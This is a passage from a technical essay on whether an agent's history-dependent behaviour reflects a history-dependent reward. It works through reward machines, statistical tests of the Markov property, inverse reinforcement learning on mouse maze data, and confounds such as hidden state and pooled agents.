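So far the comparison has tested whether the agent's actions depend on its past, but not whether a reward causes that dependence. To test that, the observer needs a third model, a flexible policy that predicts actions from the state and the history without reference to any goal. It could be a table of action probabilities for each cell and each recent sequence of cells, or a neural network trained to predict the next action.

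In the corridor, such a policy might be "go right with probability p after Left and q after Right". It makes exactly the same predictions as the two-node machine for some choice of rewards, and has the same number of free probabilities. No record from the corridor can separate them. **If the policy-only model predicts as well as the reward machine, the data support memory but not a history-dependent goal.**

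If the machine's rewards at the two ends were required to be equal, it would have one free parameter. This would reduce its BIC penalty by 2.3 nats and worsen its fit by only 0.1 nats. But the rule "alternate with probability p" also has one parameter and involves no reward.

Since some unrestricted history-dependent reward can fit any policy that occasionally slips, a reward machine can beat a flexible policy only by predicting equally well with fewer parameters. This is more likely in a larger environment. Suppose an agent with four memory nodes moves around a grid of 16 cells, with four moves available in each. A table of its action probabilities has 16 × 4 × 3 = 192 free parameters. A machine that pays a single reward for completing a round of the grid might predict all of these probabilities from one parameter, because they can be computed by planning for that reward. With 10,000 decisions,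 BIC would penalise the table by about 880 nats more than the machine. The machine also predicts what the agent will do in cells it has rarely visited, for which the table has almost no data.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, carried out a comparison of this kind. They moved a triangle around a small grid that contained four coloured balloons, and asked whether its path was more probable under a mixture of "agents" or a mixture of "devices". Each agent tries to reach one balloon and sometimes makes a mistake. Each device chooses its move from what is in front of it and the move it made last. The table shows minus the log-likelihood of each path in nats, so the lower number wins:

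| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The circling triangle needs to remember its last move, but a model without goals explains its behaviour far better than a model with any of the four goals. An observer who compared only kinds of reward would have missed this explanation.

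The fifth path shows that a win for the policy-only model can also mislead. The devices beat agents with one fixed goal by 28 nats, but when Orseau and colleagues let the agents switch goals along the way, the agents' figure fell from 92.1 to 30.3 and they easily beat the devices. Such a win may therefore mean only that the observer left the right kind of reward out of the comparison. The same could be true of the circling triangle, because none of the agents had a reward for circling. A four-node reward machine could supply one, and the result would then depend on the prior probabilities given to that machine and to a short list of reactions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds.

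*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related measure that leaves out the devices. It scores a policy by how much better a soft-optimal model of some goal predicts it than uniformly random choice does, with the temperature set to give the best prediction. A mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats per choice. The alternating agent scores 0.495 nats per choice for a goal of alternating, because the best Markovian model of it happens to be the coin toss, which is also this measure's baseline.

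A high score doesn't show that the agent has the goal, since the rule "alternate with probability p" would score just as well. As with Shah's utility function, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the candidate goals can depend freely on the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore limit the goals to chosen variables, such as environment states, and mention penalising complex goals as an alternative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that behavioural measures depend on assumptions built into the formal definitions of goals and agents. In the corridor, those assumptions include which histories the reward may depend on.

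The comparison should also include a memoryless policy with no reward. For the earlier agent that switches between two rooms 80% of the time, a two-node machine fits 0.193 nats per decision better than a reward for entering a room, but so does a memoryless policy.

### Tests of the Markov property

Statisticians have developed direct tests of whether a process depends on its past. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, test whether the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Their method has four steps:

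1. Train one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to "predict" the previous state and action from the current ones.
2. Multiply the errors of the two models. If the process is Markovian, the products average zero.
3. Repeat this for many functions of the data and many gaps in time, and take the largest average.
4. Reject the Markov property if this is larger than chance would produce, according to a simulation.

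If the test rejects, the observer can add the previous step to the state and test again. Shi and colleagues applied this procedure to eight weeks of hourly data on blood glucose, food, exercise and insulin from six people with diabetes. The test rejected states covering one, two and three hours but not four, with p-values of 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. They also simulated a game in which a tiger hides behind one of two doors and the player hears only unreliable noises. There the test often rejected even with many past steps in the state, as it should when part of the state stays hidden.

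This test applies to the environment rather than the agent. In the corridor, the current cell and move determine the next cell however the agent chose the move, so the test would detect nothing even though the agent alternates. Shi and colleagues assume that the recorded actions depend only on the current state, which is the point in question when an observer asks about the agent's reward. The test also wouldn't reveal the earlier feeder that refills when the agent visits the opposite end, unless the record included the food.

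To test the agent instead, the observer has to check whether the past helps to predict the action once the state is known. In the corridor, a two-by-two table of the last end visited against the next move is enough. The standard likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, or about 99 for 100 decisions at 95% alternation. If the policy were memoryless, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A rejection shows that the policy is not memoryless but, like the policy-only model, doesn't explain why.

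Newer work has improved the environment tests, but they still test the same property. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reviews a 2023 test by Zhou and colleagues that learns to generate the next state instead of predicting averages. On the diabetes data, it also selects four hours at the 5% level. Shi considers its p-values more reliable because simulations showed that the 2020 test sometimes rejects too often. Both tests can miss some forms of dependence entirely, so failing to reject does not prove that a process is Markovian.

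*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score from 0 to 1. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The score is the share of the remaining error that two earlier steps help to remove. Mysore added noise that carried over from one step to the next, in 16 combinations of a simulated task and a learning algorithm. The score rose as the carry-over got stronger in seven combinations but fell in eight, mainly in tasks with few variables, where the forest had already accounted for the noise. A low score is therefore weak evidence that history doesn't matter. Like the other tests, this one concerns observations, not goals.

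### Limits of data and computation

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, which limits how flexible the policy-only model can be. Suppose the observer gives the corridor agent a separate probability of going right for each possible sequence of the last five ends. This model has 32 probabilities, 31 more than the Markovian model, and with 100 decisions the BIC penalty for the extra 31 is 71 nats. Even perfect prediction would raise the log-likelihood by only 100 ln 2, or 69 nats, so the observer would choose the Markovian model, although remembering just the last end raises the log-likelihood by 49.5 nats. The observer therefore can't rule out memory just because the Markovian model beats one history model with too many parameters.

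Treating the whole record of cells as a chain takes even more parameters. *Two new Markov order estimators* gives |A|ᵏ(|A| − 1) free parameters for a chain with |A| symbols in which each symbol depends on the previous k. For three cells, this is 6, 18 and 54 for k = 1, 2 and 3, although the corridor's layout rules out many combinations.

*Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013) reports that, with enough data, BIC's estimate of the history length settles on the true length if that length is finite, but grows without limit if the process has infinite memory. *Non Asymptotic Performance of Some Markov Chains Order Estimators* (2012) reports that BIC does not perform well on fairly small samples.

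Infinite memory in this sense can be very simple. Suppose a red or green light occasionally flashes in the corridor, and the agent prefers Right after red and Left after green until the next flash. No fixed number of recent steps always includes the last flash, so the estimated memory length would keep growing as the record gets longer. A machine with two nodes can store the colour of the last flash until the next one.

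Reward machines save data in this way, but finding the right one can take a lot of computation. With three labels, there are about 17 million possible transition tables for four nodes and about 5 × 10²¹ for eight. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with given data is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve a huge class of other problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, point out that Gold's automata produce an output on each transition, and they correct errors in later attempts to adapt the proof to automata that only accept or reject. Gold's original version is closer to the problem of finding a reward machine, which also produces its output, the reward, on each transition.

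Finding a machine that is nearly the smallest is also hard in general. Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that, unless all NP problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee a machine whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, prove that finding the smallest machine remains NP-hard even when the data consist of one long run with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. An observer who watches one agent and can't restart it has similar data.

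Dumitru and colleagues review a proof that derives the difficulty from the problem of colouring the points of a network with K colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Each point becomes a history, and each link becomes a pair of histories that must lead to different nodes, like the negative examples in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*. Such a colouring exists exactly when a machine with K + 1 nodes fits the data. These results concern the worst case, but the solver in that paper needed only seconds for its small tasks.

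An incomplete search biases the comparison towards the Markovian model, because the best machine it finds gives only a lower bound on how well the best machine of that size could fit. If the Markovian model wins, the search may have missed the right machine. But if the machine it found beats the Markovian model on fresh data, that result holds even if a better machine exists.

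## Fits compared on the behaviour of mice

The fullest comparison so far covers four IRL methods fitted to recordings of thirsty mice in a maze. Each method treats the past differently.

### Ten mice and a slow water port

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues let ten water-restricted mice move freely through a labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. The labyrinth forks in two at every junction and has 127 locations, 64 of them dead ends. A port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

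A mouse made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds, so about 50 decisions fit into the 90-second delay. After only ten rewards, the mice could follow a route that amounts to picking one option out of about a thousand.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) cut the recordings into 238 trajectories, each 500 steps and about 15 minutes long. The state is the mouse's location, and the action is a left or right turn, either deeper into the maze or back towards the entrance. The state does not include how thirsty the mouse is or when the port last gave water.

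### History in the reward and history in the switch

Dynamic IRL (DIRL), which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow published in 2022, assumes that a mouse's reward changes gradually. The reward at time t is a weighted sum of a few maps that each assign a value to every location, and the weights change by a small random amount at each step.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, replaced the drift with abrupt changes. In their method, HIQL, the mouse pursues one of several goals at a time. Each goal has its own Markovian reward, and the probability of the next goal depends only on the current one. Fitting alternates between estimating the probability that each move served each goal and refitting each goal's reward to the moves, weighted by those probabilities. Zhu and colleagues report that HIQL predicts the maze data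 better than DIRL and conclude that goals change in steps. But in a simulated grid, HIQL also beat DIRL when both had only one goal, so some of its advantage may come from how it fits a reward.

Ke and colleagues' method, SWIRL, adds history in two places. The probability of changing goals can depend on the mouse's location, and each goal's reward can depend on a short window of recent locations. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) returns to a Markovian reward for each goal and makes only the switching between goals depend on history. Its method, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network that carries a summary of the trajectory from step to step and outputs a probability for each goal.

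| Method | Reward | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DIRL | weighted sum of maps | weights drift at random |
| HIQL | Markovian for each goal | next goal depends on the current goal |
| SWIRL | depends on recent locations for each goal | next goal depends on the current goal and location |
| PRISM | Markovian for each goal | recurrent network reads the whole trajectory |

An agent whose reward depends on history can behave the same way as one that switches between Markovian rewards depending on history. Suppose an agent in the corridor wants to reach Right until it gets there, then wants to reach Left until it gets there, and so on. Each goal has a Markovian reward of 1 for reaching the desired end. At λ = 1/ln 19, the agent goes to that end 95% of the time, because both ends lead straight back to Middle and differ only in the immediate reward. If it returns to the end it has just left, its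 goal stays the same. Its choices therefore exactly match those of the agent with the two-node reward machine.

The two agents plan differently, however. All three goal-switching methods compute each goal's policy as if that goal would last forever, whereas an agent with a reward machine also plans for the next node. In a maze with two equally distant water ports, an agent that planned for the trip home after drinking would prefer the port nearer home, while an agent that only switched goals would have no preference. The labyrinth has only one port, so the mice never faced this choice.

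### Scores in the maze

Ke and colleagues fitted SWIRL to 80% of the trajectories and measured the log-likelihood of the other 20%, over ten runs. They compared four versions, with and without location-dependent switching and with rewards that depend on one location or two. The version without location-dependent switching and with one-location rewards is equivalent to HIQL. They show the scores only as box plots, but location-dependent switching and two-location rewards both improved the held-out log-likelihood, and the version with both scored highest of the four. Rewards that depend on three or four locations scored higher still.

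The goals were easy to interpret. With three goals, the best of the four versions found one for water, one for home (the entrance) and one for exploring. Ke and colleagues had not given it the position of the port or the entrance. Its water segments usually ended with a visit to the port. The other versions switched goals more often and produced some water segments with no visit to the port.

Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 trajectories with five-fold cross-validation, fitting each model to four fifths of the data and testing it on the rest, five times over:

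| Model | Goals | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward | 1 | −0.87 |
| SWIRL, two-location rewards | 3 | −0.73 |
| PRISM | 2 | −0.76 |
| PRISM | 3 | −0.65 |
| PRISM | 6 | −0.52 |

If the scores are averages per step, the model with a single reward gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 42%, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 52% for PRISM with three goals. Over 500 steps, PRISM's log-likelihood would be about 40 nats higher than SWIRL's.

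That lead may not reflect better prediction. PRISM's network takes the mouse's current move as an input when it computes the probabilities of the goals, and Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the test score. If they used those probabilities to score the same move, the model's input already included the move it was supposed to predict. Suppose an agent in the corridor tosses a coin at Middle to choose an end, and a model has two goals, each of which predicts its own end with 95% probability. A network that has the move as an input can always pick the matching goal, so the model would score ln 0.95, or −0.05, per choice. A prediction made before the toss can't average better than ln 0.5, or −0.69. Extra goals would give such a network more ways to match the move, so the steady rise in PRISM's score with the number of goals doesn't show that it predicts better either.

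As Ke and colleagues define the score, SWIRL predicts each move from earlier steps only. If Sheng and colleagues scored it that way, its lead of 0.14 over the single reward is the stronger evidence. Their single reward can depend on the action as well as the location, so it can match any memoryless policy. SWIRL's lead therefore suggests that a mouse's past helps to predict its next move even when its location is known.

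This could be true even if no mouse ever changed its goal. The models pool about 24 trajectories from each of ten mice. If some mice always preferred water and others always preferred exploring, a mouse's earlier moves would show which kind it was and so help predict its later ones. The water segments that end at the port are better evidence of switching within a trajectory.

### Why two locations are not enough

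A reward that depends on the current and previous locations is a reward for moving from one location to another, so it is Markovian, although Ke and colleagues call it non-Markovian.

Suppose a mouse has just moved from location x to location y. It receives the reward r(x, y) whatever it does next. Its choice at y affects only later rewards, such as r(y, z) for moving on to z, and these don't depend on x. The soft-optimal policy is therefore memoryless as long as the goal stays the same. SWIRL's general definition also lets the reward depend on the current action, which would allow the choice at y to depend on x, but the maze rewards that Ke and colleagues present depend only on the two locations.

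The fit may therefore improve from one location to two for reasons unrelated to memory. A reward for moving can explain memoryless behaviour that a reward for being somewhere cannot, as with the earlier agent that switches between two rooms.

The further gains from using three and four locations are better evidence of history dependence. With a three-location reward, the choice at y can depend on x, and with four it can also depend on the location before x. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse relies on its recent path because it doesn't know the whole maze. If so, the extra history reflects the mouse's limited knowledge rather than its goals.

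Ke and colleagues also tested SWIRL in a simulated 5×5 grid, where they knew the true rewards. The agent switched between a home goal and a water goal, and the water goal rewarded it for arriving at the port or leaving it. Only the version of SWIRL with two-location rewards and location-dependent switching recovered the rewards accurately. That version has the same structure as the simulated agent, so the result shows that the method can recover such rewards when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for mice.

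The fitted rewards for the real port need similar caution. Under the exploring goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rewards were 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere. Ke and colleagues connect this pattern to the delay, since a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by staying. But the numbers don't measure how much a mouse likes leaving the port, because potential shaping can change all three without changing the behaviour. For example, with SWIRL's discount factor of 0.95, every choice stays the same if we add 1 to the reward for leaving, add 0.05 to the reward for staying and subtract 0.95 from the reward for arriving.

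### Mice with nothing to find

Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena without explicit reward, using recordings that Markowitz and colleagues published in 2023. Software had divided the mice's movements into "syllables" such as grooming and sniffing. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most common syllables, merged repeats and formed 159 trajectories of 300 syllables each. The state was the current syllable and the action was the next one.

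Adding the previous syllable to the reward lowered the held-out log-likelihood, with or without state-dependent switching. Ke and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour has only Markovian dependence. They also suspect that the way they prepared the data contributed to the result. They merged repeated syllables and dropped rare ones, so the time between one syllable and the next can vary a lot, which makes any dependence on history harder to detect.

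The larger model's size is another possible cause. With five goals, a separate set of probabilities for each pair of previous and current syllables adds about 2,200 free probabilities. Estimating them from some 38,000 steps would worsen the fit to new data by roughly 0.03 nats per step. If knowing the previous syllable improved the fit by less than that, the larger model would score worse even though history mattered.

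Ke and colleagues also used this dataset to compare SWIRL with two models that have no rewards. The first, an autoregressive hidden Markov model, switches between several sets of transition probabilities, without any assumption that the mouse is pursuing something. The second is a variant with state-dependent switching. All four versions of SWIRL scored higher than both, so the researchers conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour.

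But the SWIRL paper also points out that SWIRL reduces to the autoregressive model when each action determines the next state, as it does here. SWIRL without added history can therefore make the same predictions as the autoregressive model, which has no rewards. Its higher score must come from how the two models were fitted to the data, so it isn't evidence that the mice have goals.

Markowitz and colleagues had also recorded dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, in the mice's brains, which allowed one check that did not rely on behaviour alone. The fitted rewards for two of the five goals correlated with average dopamine fluctuations, at 0.40 and 0.48. This gives some support for interpreting those two as rewards, but none for history dependence, because the best model's rewards had no added history.

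### A simulated agent that gives up

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose switching between goals depends on its past. In a 5×5 grid with barriers, the agent heads for one corner until it switches to the opposite corner. Each time it meets a barrier, a hidden frustration counter c goes up by one. The probability of switching is 0.15c, capped at 0.9, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. Each goal is a fixed place, so the history affects only the switching.

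They generated 1,024 trajectories and again used five-fold cross-validation. PRISM had the highest test log-likelihood, but HIQL, whose switching has no memory beyond the current goal, followed closely. They also measured how far the inferred value of each location was from its true value. Lower numbers are better:

| Model | Error for the first goal | Error after giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
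| HIQL | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| One fixed reward | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

In Sheng and colleagues' table, the single fixed reward has a lower error than PRISM for the first goal, although they write that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals. PRISM's advantage over HIQL is small compared with the variation between folds.

We should expect a small advantage. If the agent can switch only when it meets a barrier, it meets about 2.9 barriers on average before giving up. A model without a counter could match that average by assuming a constant 34% chance of giving up at each barrier. Even if an observer could see every switch, knowing the counter would improve the predictions by only about 0.23 nats per switch. The observer sees only moves, and most moves between switches carry no information about the counter. Held-out log-likelihood is therefore a weak test of whether switching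 depends on accumulated experience. A model with memoryless switching could predict a mouse's moves almost as well even if the mouse's goals depended on a long history.

### A constant wish for water

Ke and colleagues write that the 90-second limit forces mice to leave the port after drinking and leads to a non-Markovian internal reward. But the limit is a property of the port, so even a mouse whose desire for water never changed would act on its past.

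Suppose a mouse's reward is always 1 for a drink and 0 for anything else. Just after drinking, a soft-optimal mouse wanders almost at random, because it can't earn another reward until the 90 seconds have passed. As the 90 seconds run out, it heads back, because arriving late would delay the next drink. It therefore turns one way at a junction soon after a drink and another way at the same junction later, although its reward for drinking has not changed. Whether the port is ready is a hidden state, like whether the corridor's feeders have refilled.

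Such a mouse could wait at the port instead of leaving. Its leaving shows only that waiting has little advantage over going elsewhere. A constant interest in exploring would be enough to draw the mouse away until the port was ready again.

Adding the time since the last drink to the state would make this mouse's reward Markovian. Counting up to 50 decisions at each of 127 locations gives about 6,500 states, which is few enough for ordinary IRL. SWIRL's windows are too short to track this time, because four locations cover only about five seconds. SWIRL can partly make up for this by switching goals at the port, from water to exploring, and switching back later. PRISM's network could learn to count the steps since the last visit. Either model could therefore fit better than a single reward over locations because it tracks visits to the port, even if the mouse's preferences never changed.

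The mice's thirst may well have changed too. If a mouse is less thirsty after a drink, its reward for water does depend on its history. But thirst and the port's delay both reset with each drink, so either would produce much the same pattern of leaving and returning. A better fit from a model that tracks the last drink therefore doesn't show which of them is responsible.

The same problem affects reward machines. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* also includes a test on real data from mouse experiments. If mice turned different ways at a junction depending on whether they had just drunk, the two histories would form a negative example and rule out a one-node machine. This would happen whether the mice were less thirsty or merely knew that the port was empty.

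The mice's knowledge of the maze also changes over time. Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally for their rewards, since the animals were already taking the best route to the water within the first hour. But the mice may not have known the rest of the maze, which is how Ke and colleagues themselves explain the longer windows. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, studied mice in a different, reconfigurable labyrinth. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the animal builds a model of its surroundings. A mouse with a fixed reward could therefore make a different choice at the same junction later, because it had learned where each turn led.

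## Other reasons why behaviour depends on the past

The mice's behaviour might have depended on their past because of thirst, the port's delay or their growing knowledge of the maze. The same problem arises with any agent, and in the corridor we can work out exactly which explanations fit the behaviour.

### Food at the other end

Suppose a piece of food always lies at whichever end of the corridor the agent did not visit last. When the agent eats it, a new piece appears at the opposite end. This agent doesn't care about alternating. It receives a reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, and it can see where the food is. The table compares it with the original agent, whose reward machine records the last end visited:

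| Cell | Last end (original) | Food (twin) | Move | Reward in both | Next cell | Last end afterwards | Food afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | at Right | to Middle | 0 | Middle | Left | at Right |
| Middle | Left | at Right | right | 1 | Right | Right | at Left |
| Middle | Left | at Right | left | 0 | Left | Left | at Right |
| Middle | Right | at Left | left | 1 | Left | Left | at Right |
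| Middle | Right | at Left | right | 0 | Right | Right | at Left |
| Right | Right | at Left | to Middle | 0 | Middle | Right | at Left |

The two product MDPs differ only in their state labels. "Food at Right" in one corresponds to "last end was Left" in the other, and "food at Left" corresponds to "last end was Right". They have the same starting state, transitions and rewards, so they also have the same action values and soft-optimal policy. At λ = 1/ln 19, both agents alternate 95% of the time, and any given sequence of cells has the same probability under both. An observer who records only the agent's position therefore can't use likelihood, including held-out likelihood, to tell the agents apart, however long the record.

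Any reward machine's rewards can also come from a reward function that depends only on the current and next states of the world. Suppose the world's state includes a fact x, which starts as the machine's first node u₀ and changes to δ(x, L(s′)) when the agent enters s′. The reward is then ρ(x, L(s′)). This is the same construction as the product MDP, except that the node describes the world rather than the agent's memory.

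If the state is only which of the three cells the agent is in, the reward for food also depends on history, because reaching Right is only sometimes rewarded. The observer is therefore correct to reject a Markovian reward over the cells for either agent. But this doesn't show whether the past matters to the agent or only determines where the food is. The two agents would behave differently if somebody moved the food.

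*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) turns history-dependent rewards into Markovian ones by working backwards from the rewards. It looks for reward conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state earn different rewards on different occasions. In the corridor, moving from Middle to Right earns 1 after a visit to Left and 0 after a visit to Right. An integer program then assigns a node to the state before and after every recorded step. Each transition must lead from a given node to only one next node, and steps with the same nodes must not conflict. The method starts with two nodes and adds another whenever no assignment works. The transitions that change the node are the "hidden triggers". Two nodes are enough for the corridor, where the triggers are the moves from Middle to either end.

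This method needs the rewards but no labels. Even with the rewards, it could not tell the twins apart, because both agents receive the same rewards after the same moves. Hyde and Santos say their nodes capture "hidden or historical features", and the method does not distinguish hidden features from historical ones. It does not need to for their purpose, which is to train an agent to collect the reward.

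### Remembering in order to know

Now suppose the hungry agent can't see beyond its own cell. It knows the rule about the food, so it can still find the next piece, but only by remembering which end it visited last. It needs memory to know where the food is, although it wants only to eat.

The usual model for such an agent is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives an observation o instead of the state. Everything useful in its past fits into a belief state, a probability b(s) for each state it might be in. After action a and a new observation o′, the belief becomes

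b′(s′) ∝ ω(s′, o′) Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where ω(s′, o′) is the probability of observing o′ in state s′. In the corridor, the agent is always certain where the food is, so its belief has only two possible values at Middle. They correspond to the two nodes of the original reward machine. We now have three agents with the same behaviour: one is rewarded for alternating, one sees the food, and one works out where the food must be.

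Reward machines can store beliefs as well as tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues did this for their agent that looks for a cookie. Pressing a button in a yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in a red or a blue room, and eating it earns 1. They give three machines that all pay this same reward:

- The one-node machine predicts every reward correctly but gives the agent no useful memory.
- The three-node machine sends the agent to the button, then to the blue room and, if the cookie isn't there, to the red room.
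- The four-node machine records whether there is no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the red room or a cookie in the blue room.

They call the four-node machine "perfect" because it makes the rest of the past irrelevant to prediction, and they prove that an optimal policy for such a machine is also optimal for the original problem.

The extra nodes have nothing to do with what the agent wants. But an observer using the method of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* would see the agent go from the hallway to one of three rooms depending on its history, and would need at least three nodes to explain this.

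Recording the cookie's position would not make this agent's policy memoryless. When the cookie is in the red room, the agent in the hallway goes to the blue room if it hasn't looked there yet and to the red room if it has, so its choice depends on history even when the observer knows the full state of the world. Adding the food to the record would make the policy memoryless for the agent that sees the food. A more complete state description therefore removes the dependence on history when the observer was missing information, but not when the agent was.

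Someone who sees the rewards can separate the memory needed to predict rewards from the memory needed to predict the next observation. In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) fit a reward machine for the first and a transition machine for the second. In their example, the agent must fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The agent is rewarded for sitting down only after it has visited the toilet, so the smallest reward machine has two nodes and doesn't track the key. The transition machine has to track the key, because going up from the corridor leads into the locked room only if the agent has it.

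An observer would see an agent head first for the key, then for the locked room and then for the sofa. The observer would naturally explain this with a three-stage machine, which has one more stage than the reward requires.

A transition machine can be fitted without rewards, so this observer could at least fit that part. If the same move from the same place has different results after different histories, the state description is missing something about the world. This comparison would reveal the key but not the food in the corridor, because the food never affects where the agent can go.

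*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* identifies incomplete knowledge and the structure of the task as the two main sources of memory. The paper aims to uncover the second kind from the agent's policy, but it assumes that the agent knows the state and acts on a reward machine, so all memory counts as part of the task.

One of its experiments shows why that assumption matters. A robot in a 4×4 grid travels back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Given the robot's action probabilities after histories of up to nine states, the method recovered the true machine, apart from the names of its nodes and labels. Part of the machine's memory records whether the robot has visited the pick-up point since its last drop-off. In a real warehouse, this would also indicate whether the robot was carrying a parcel. A constant reward for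 delivering parcels would then explain the trips equally well, with the parcel as the hidden state.

### Several agents in one record

A record can also show dependence on the past even if none of the agents in it has memory. Suppose two agents contribute equally to a record of the corridor. One goes left on 90% of its visits to Middle and the other goes right on 90%, whatever happened before. Each has a memoryless policy, which a Markovian reward explains.

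In the pooled record, each direction accounts for half the choices. But the next choice repeats the last one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, because a left turn probably came from the agent that prefers Left. A two-node machine that rewards repetition therefore fits better than a single Markovian reward by 0.22 nats per decision, or 22 nats over 100 decisions, which is nearly ten times the BIC penalty for the extra parameter. Holding out whole runs doesn't expose the mistake, since the held-out runs come from the same two agents and show the same pattern.

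If the observer knows which agent made each run, fitting the agents separately removes the apparent dependence on past choices. Otherwise, looking further back than the last turn helps a little to distinguish a mix of agents from a single agent that tends to repeat its last choice. In the pooled record, the probability of going left is 82% after one left turn and 89% after two, but only 50% after a right turn followed by a left. For a single agent that repeated its last choice 82% of the time, all three would be 82%.

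A more complex single agent can still match the pool exactly. Let d be the number of left turns so far minus the number of right turns. If the agent goes left with probability (0.9 · 9ᵈ + 0.1)/(9ᵈ + 1), it starts at 50% and increasingly favours the end it has chosen more often. Every sequence of choices is then as probable as in the pooled record. An exact match requires counting without limit, which no reward machine can do, but a machine that stopped counting at a difference of three would come very close.

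Economists have faced this problem for decades. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment changed something for them or because they were more prone to it all along. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first "true" and the second "spurious" state dependence, and compares four schemes in which people draw red or black balls from urns:

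1. Everyone has the same urn and puts each ball back, so the past predicts nothing.
2. People have different urns and put each ball back. Past draws predict future ones only because they reveal which urn a person has.
3. Everyone starts with the same urn, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls.
4. Everyone starts with the same urn, and somebody replaces part of its contents at random after each draw, whatever the draw was.

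Only the third has true state dependence. The two corridor agents are an example of the second.

In the fourth scheme, a hidden state changes by itself. Suppose the food in the corridor switches ends between visits to Middle with probability 10%, wherever the agent goes, and the agent heads for the food 95% of the time. An observer who can't see the food will see the agent go right 82% of the time after one right turn, 85% after two in a row and 86% after three. Unlike with the twin, the exact probability keeps changing as the history gets longer, so a reward machine would need more and more nodes to match it.

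Heckman's remedy is to study each person's own history, or to give each person a separate intercept in a regression of present on past employment. People who are always likely to work have also worked more in the past, so a regression without separate intercepts counts their tendency to work as an effect of past employment. Heckman found that past employment affected current employment among women past their childbearing years, even after allowing for differences between them, but that the effect was weak for younger women. Methods that controlled poorly for those differences greatly overstated the effect.

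The answer also depends on how the model treats the factors it omits. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* describes an earlier consensus that lasting differences between women were very important. Hyslop challenged that consensus in 1999, finding that these differences mattered much less once the model allowed random influences to carry over from one period to the next.

Separate histories are not always enough. Take an urn with one red and one black ball, and after every draw return the ball with another of the same colour. The chance of two reds in a row is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. Now give each person an unchanging urn instead, with every share of red from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of two reds is again ⅓, and the two schemes also agree on the probability of every longer sequence. The first has true state dependence and the second has none, but no test on the recorded draws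 can separate them. (In Heckman's own third scheme, black draws add nothing, so the share of red keeps rising and a long history would reveal it.)

Even true state dependence need not involve the reward, because Heckman's definition covers changes in prices or constraints as well as preferences. For instance, work experience may raise a woman's wage, which makes working more attractive even if her preferences stay the same. In the corridor, both the alternating agent and its hungry twin would count as truly state-dependent.

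### Learning during the recording

The models so far assume that the agent already knows how to get its reward. An agent that is still learning acts on its past because its estimates come from experience. One standard method, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reviews, is Q-learning. After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate of the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

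The step size η sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest evidence.

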